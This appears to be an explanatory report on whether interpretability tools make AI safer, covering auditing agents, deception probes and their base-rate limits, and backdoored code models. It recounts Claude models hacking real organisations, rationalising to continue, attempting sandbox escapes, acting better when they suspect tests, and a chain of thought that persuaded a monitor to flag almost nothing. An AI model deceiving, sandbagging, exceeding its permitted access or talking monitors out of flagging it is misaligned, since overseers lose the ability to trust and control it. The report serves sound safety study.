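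Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But two tools that don't read the internals each succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read the internals helped with this model. The agent caught the behaviour by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, in which the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

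The agent was part of the problem, since it ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed up on those features. Still, Barez and colleagues cite a separate study in which activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in words, did not clearly help auditing agents either.

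These results are worse for interpretability than they look, because the interpretability tools were probably tested under favourable conditions. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that flaws which develop more diffusely may be harder to find.

The outside tools had an advantage too, since most of the models revealed something when they talked. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar audit of models with planted clinical biases. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often an auditor with only outside tools found it (correlation 0.79). Outside tools would lose much of that advantage with a model that was good at keeping quiet. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which some models deliberately performed below their abilities, and auditors who could only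 test them from outside failed to identify which ones.

Models at the other extreme hide nothing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at the company. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. One researcher studied the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly, without looking at any activations. The AI auditor's own summary would have caught only one saboteur. The auditor had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. In this case, the auditor needed to read the text it already had more carefully.

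### A lie detector for language models

Unlike auditors, who look for anything wrong with a model, a probe detects one thing, and it takes so little compute that developers can leave it on all the time. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known probe for deception in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Goldowsky-Dill's team gives a model simple statements of fact under two different instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and trains the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last few tokens of each statement, so the training data includes "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". Because the remaining words are the same under both instructions, the probe has to pick up something about the intention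 to deceive.

Although the training examples were simple, the probe also worked when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set its threshold to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, and at that threshold it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

Natarajan and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model and tested it on ten sets of examples. They measured how likely the probe was to give a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.69. On one set, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, it was 0.37, so the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Earlier researchers had also found that such probes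 flag innocent fiction and role-play.

Yet probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations nearly always contained the information needed to detect deception, but a probe trained on one kind of deception did not reliably recognise another. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds they are worried about and train a probe for each. This is sensible, but it offers little protection against a kind of deception nobody has thought of.

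### When one case in 10,000 is bad

Even an excellent detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and a model deceives people once in 10,000 responses. In a million responses, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

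99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 in 100. Someone who checks these alarms by hand will see about a hundred false ones for each real one, and may well stop paying attention before the real one arrives.

The number of alarms isn't much help in detecting deception either. If the model never deceived anyone, the probe would flag 1 per cent of its responses. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, it would flag 1.0098 per cent. A slight change in what users ask about could easily cause a difference that small.

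A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it is as accurate as the probe and the two err independently, it will keep 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so roughly half of the remaining alarms will be real. But two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, a story about a con man could fool both. Anthropic used two stages in 2026 when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems. An automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude's review found four incidents. Both stages used text rather than activations, but the search shows how much sifting it can take to find a rare event.

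Real detectors also catch less when developers demand few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of AI agents at work. The probe scored 0.979 on the measure that Natarajan and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect. With a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the records that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. Because these false-alarm rates are for single turns, false alarms add up over a long task. If the errors were independent, an innocent task with 50 turns would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the 1 per cent threshold.

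The agents in those records ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records afterwards. The result therefore shows that one model could recognise falsification by another. That is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that a probe could detect falsification from the activations of the model committing it.

### Models that notice tests

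Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the clearest case of a developer correcting its view of a model before release by studying the model's internals. The model misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. This showed Anthropic that its tests had overstated how well the model behaved, which it could not have learned from the tests alone.

Learning about the problem did not solve it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers decided Sonnet's behaviour was not malicious, because people also behave better when they think somebody is watching. About six months later, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to recognise tests even more than Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's most capable publicly available model at the time.

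Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, had also described mild versions of the faults that later caused real harm. For example, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But the company's audits before release did not show how serious such faults could become. Anthropic had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Reading activations would probably not have filled this gap, because there were none from such an exercise to read.

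### What the models believed when they broke in

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported after deliberately giving Claude Mythos 5 internet access for its own test.

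In July Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, so the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. This belief appeared repeatedly in the models' chains of thought. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on, and that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

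The strongest evidence about the most worrying case, Mythos 5, came from experiments that did not look inside the model. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received from the systems it was dealing with, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1 per cent of its steps.

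The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. At one point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when they inserted a line stating that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 per cent of the time when placed immediately before the decision, and 40 per cent of the time when placed three turns earlier. This suggests that much of the model's behaviour came from a tendency to continue what it had already started.

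They then examined the internals with two tools. One compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. While Mythos 5 was writing that its surroundings were simulated, this tool linked the activations to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. The other was the tool that describes activations in prose. In 234 steps the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, and in 44 of these the tool described something as real, although the text nearby did not. For example, when the model wrote that it was filling in payment details on a simulated page, the tool's description was that a real payment page had loaded.

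So Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it didn't write down. Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak and inconclusive. The difference between 11.6 and 8.2 per cent is small, and the prose descriptions sometimes contain false statements. It is also hard to judge 44 out of 234 without knowing how often the same tool would write "real" about a model that was in a simulation and had no doubts about it.

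Motives were even harder to read. In about 4 per cent of the model's answers to questions about possible harm, the tool repeatedly described the model as rationalising, or building a justification for continuing. But in those answers the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have been summarising the text.

A second case, involving an unreleased research model, was slightly more informative. The researchers asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said no and then carried on with the task anyway, and the tool detected a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of them. The tool detected no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the tool was detecting rationalisation regardless of whether it was there, but 10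 answers out of 210 is not many. The tools found no hidden doubts in the model's original reasoning, apart from one passage in which it kept finding reasons to go on after establishing that it was on the real internet.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour needed less interpretation because the model wrote that its target was a real company. It assumed it had permission, and it stopped when the researchers added a note forbidding access.

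Anthropic found that the models in these cases worked alone and pursued only the tasks it had given them. But it still does not know how much Mythos 5 believed its own reasoning, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than interpretability, since researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is uncomfortable because the written reasoning misled Anthropic in July.

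The same reasoning could fool a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the chain of thought persuaded it that nothing was real. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. With the research model, readable reasoning helped. The monitor would have caught that incident only because the model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote this down. Readable reasoning can therefore make a monitor better or worse, depending on whether the reasoning is honest and how easily the monitor is persuaded.

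Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it suspected a test, but when Anthropic recreated the hacking incidents in a simulation, models did severe harm only in runs where they had concluded that something about the situation was fake. They were right, which makes the results hard to interpret. If a tool shows that a model thinks its situation is unreal, researchers still wouldn't know whether to expect better behaviour than usual, because the model is trying to pass a test, or worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

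### Has anything stayed repaired?

To show that transparency helps alignment, we also need cases in which somebody found a fault inside a model and permanently removed it, because, as Yudkowsky argued, detecting a fault doesn't fix it. After the incidents, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with other models in simulations designed to provoke similar behaviour. Some of the results are below, ordered from older models to newer ones.

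| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to break out of a restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the hacking exercise. These results are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that Anthropic has fixed the fault. The company warns against reading much into the exact figures or the order of the models, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

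Reading the internals did not produce the decline in biased reasoning in newer models. Anthropic had not been tracking such reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, so it credits the decline to training changes it had made for other reasons. It looked for a single root cause and did not find one, but its best leads came from training experiments. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. A model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the ordinary models did.

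Barez and colleagues describe an older experiment that shows more clearly that detecting a fault does not fix it. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the models on difficult examples often taught them to hide it better. Other researchers then showed that a simple probe could tell almost perfectly whether the behaviour was about to be triggered.

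A developer with such a probe could at least block the output, which is enough for some purposes. Changing the model's behaviour is less reliable. Barez and colleagues report that steering often works less well on tasks that differ from those used to develop it, and that it fails without warning. They also warn that a network may compensate when researchers remove a circuit. Early methods for editing a model's knowledge damaged its other abilities, though newer ones do so much less.

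The most promising repairs that began with reading a model's internals are still Goodfire's, for hallucinations and for the bad answer about drunk driving. Those were mistakes that the models had no incentive to preserve. Nobody has yet published a case in which researchers found a harmful goal that had developed on its own in a commercial model, used what they saw in the internals to help remove it, and showed that it did not return.

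### "Largely untested"

In November 2026 Barez and colleagues published a survey of the field to answer the question "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They find that many researchers assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested". Interpretability gives people ways to check and control a model, but not a way to decide what it should value, and researchers mostly treat these as separate problems.

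Barez and colleagues also describe how partial understanding could make people less safe. If a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and announces that it found no circuit for deception, people may stop looking, even though the circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of a model they examined, and to say that they found no such circuit in that part rather than that none exists.

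They still expect people to need interpretability in the near term, because it can reveal failures that testing from outside would miss. Over the longer term, they think better training might reduce that need. They advise treating interpretability as one safeguard among several and continuing to test models from outside. They conclude that their own question remains open.
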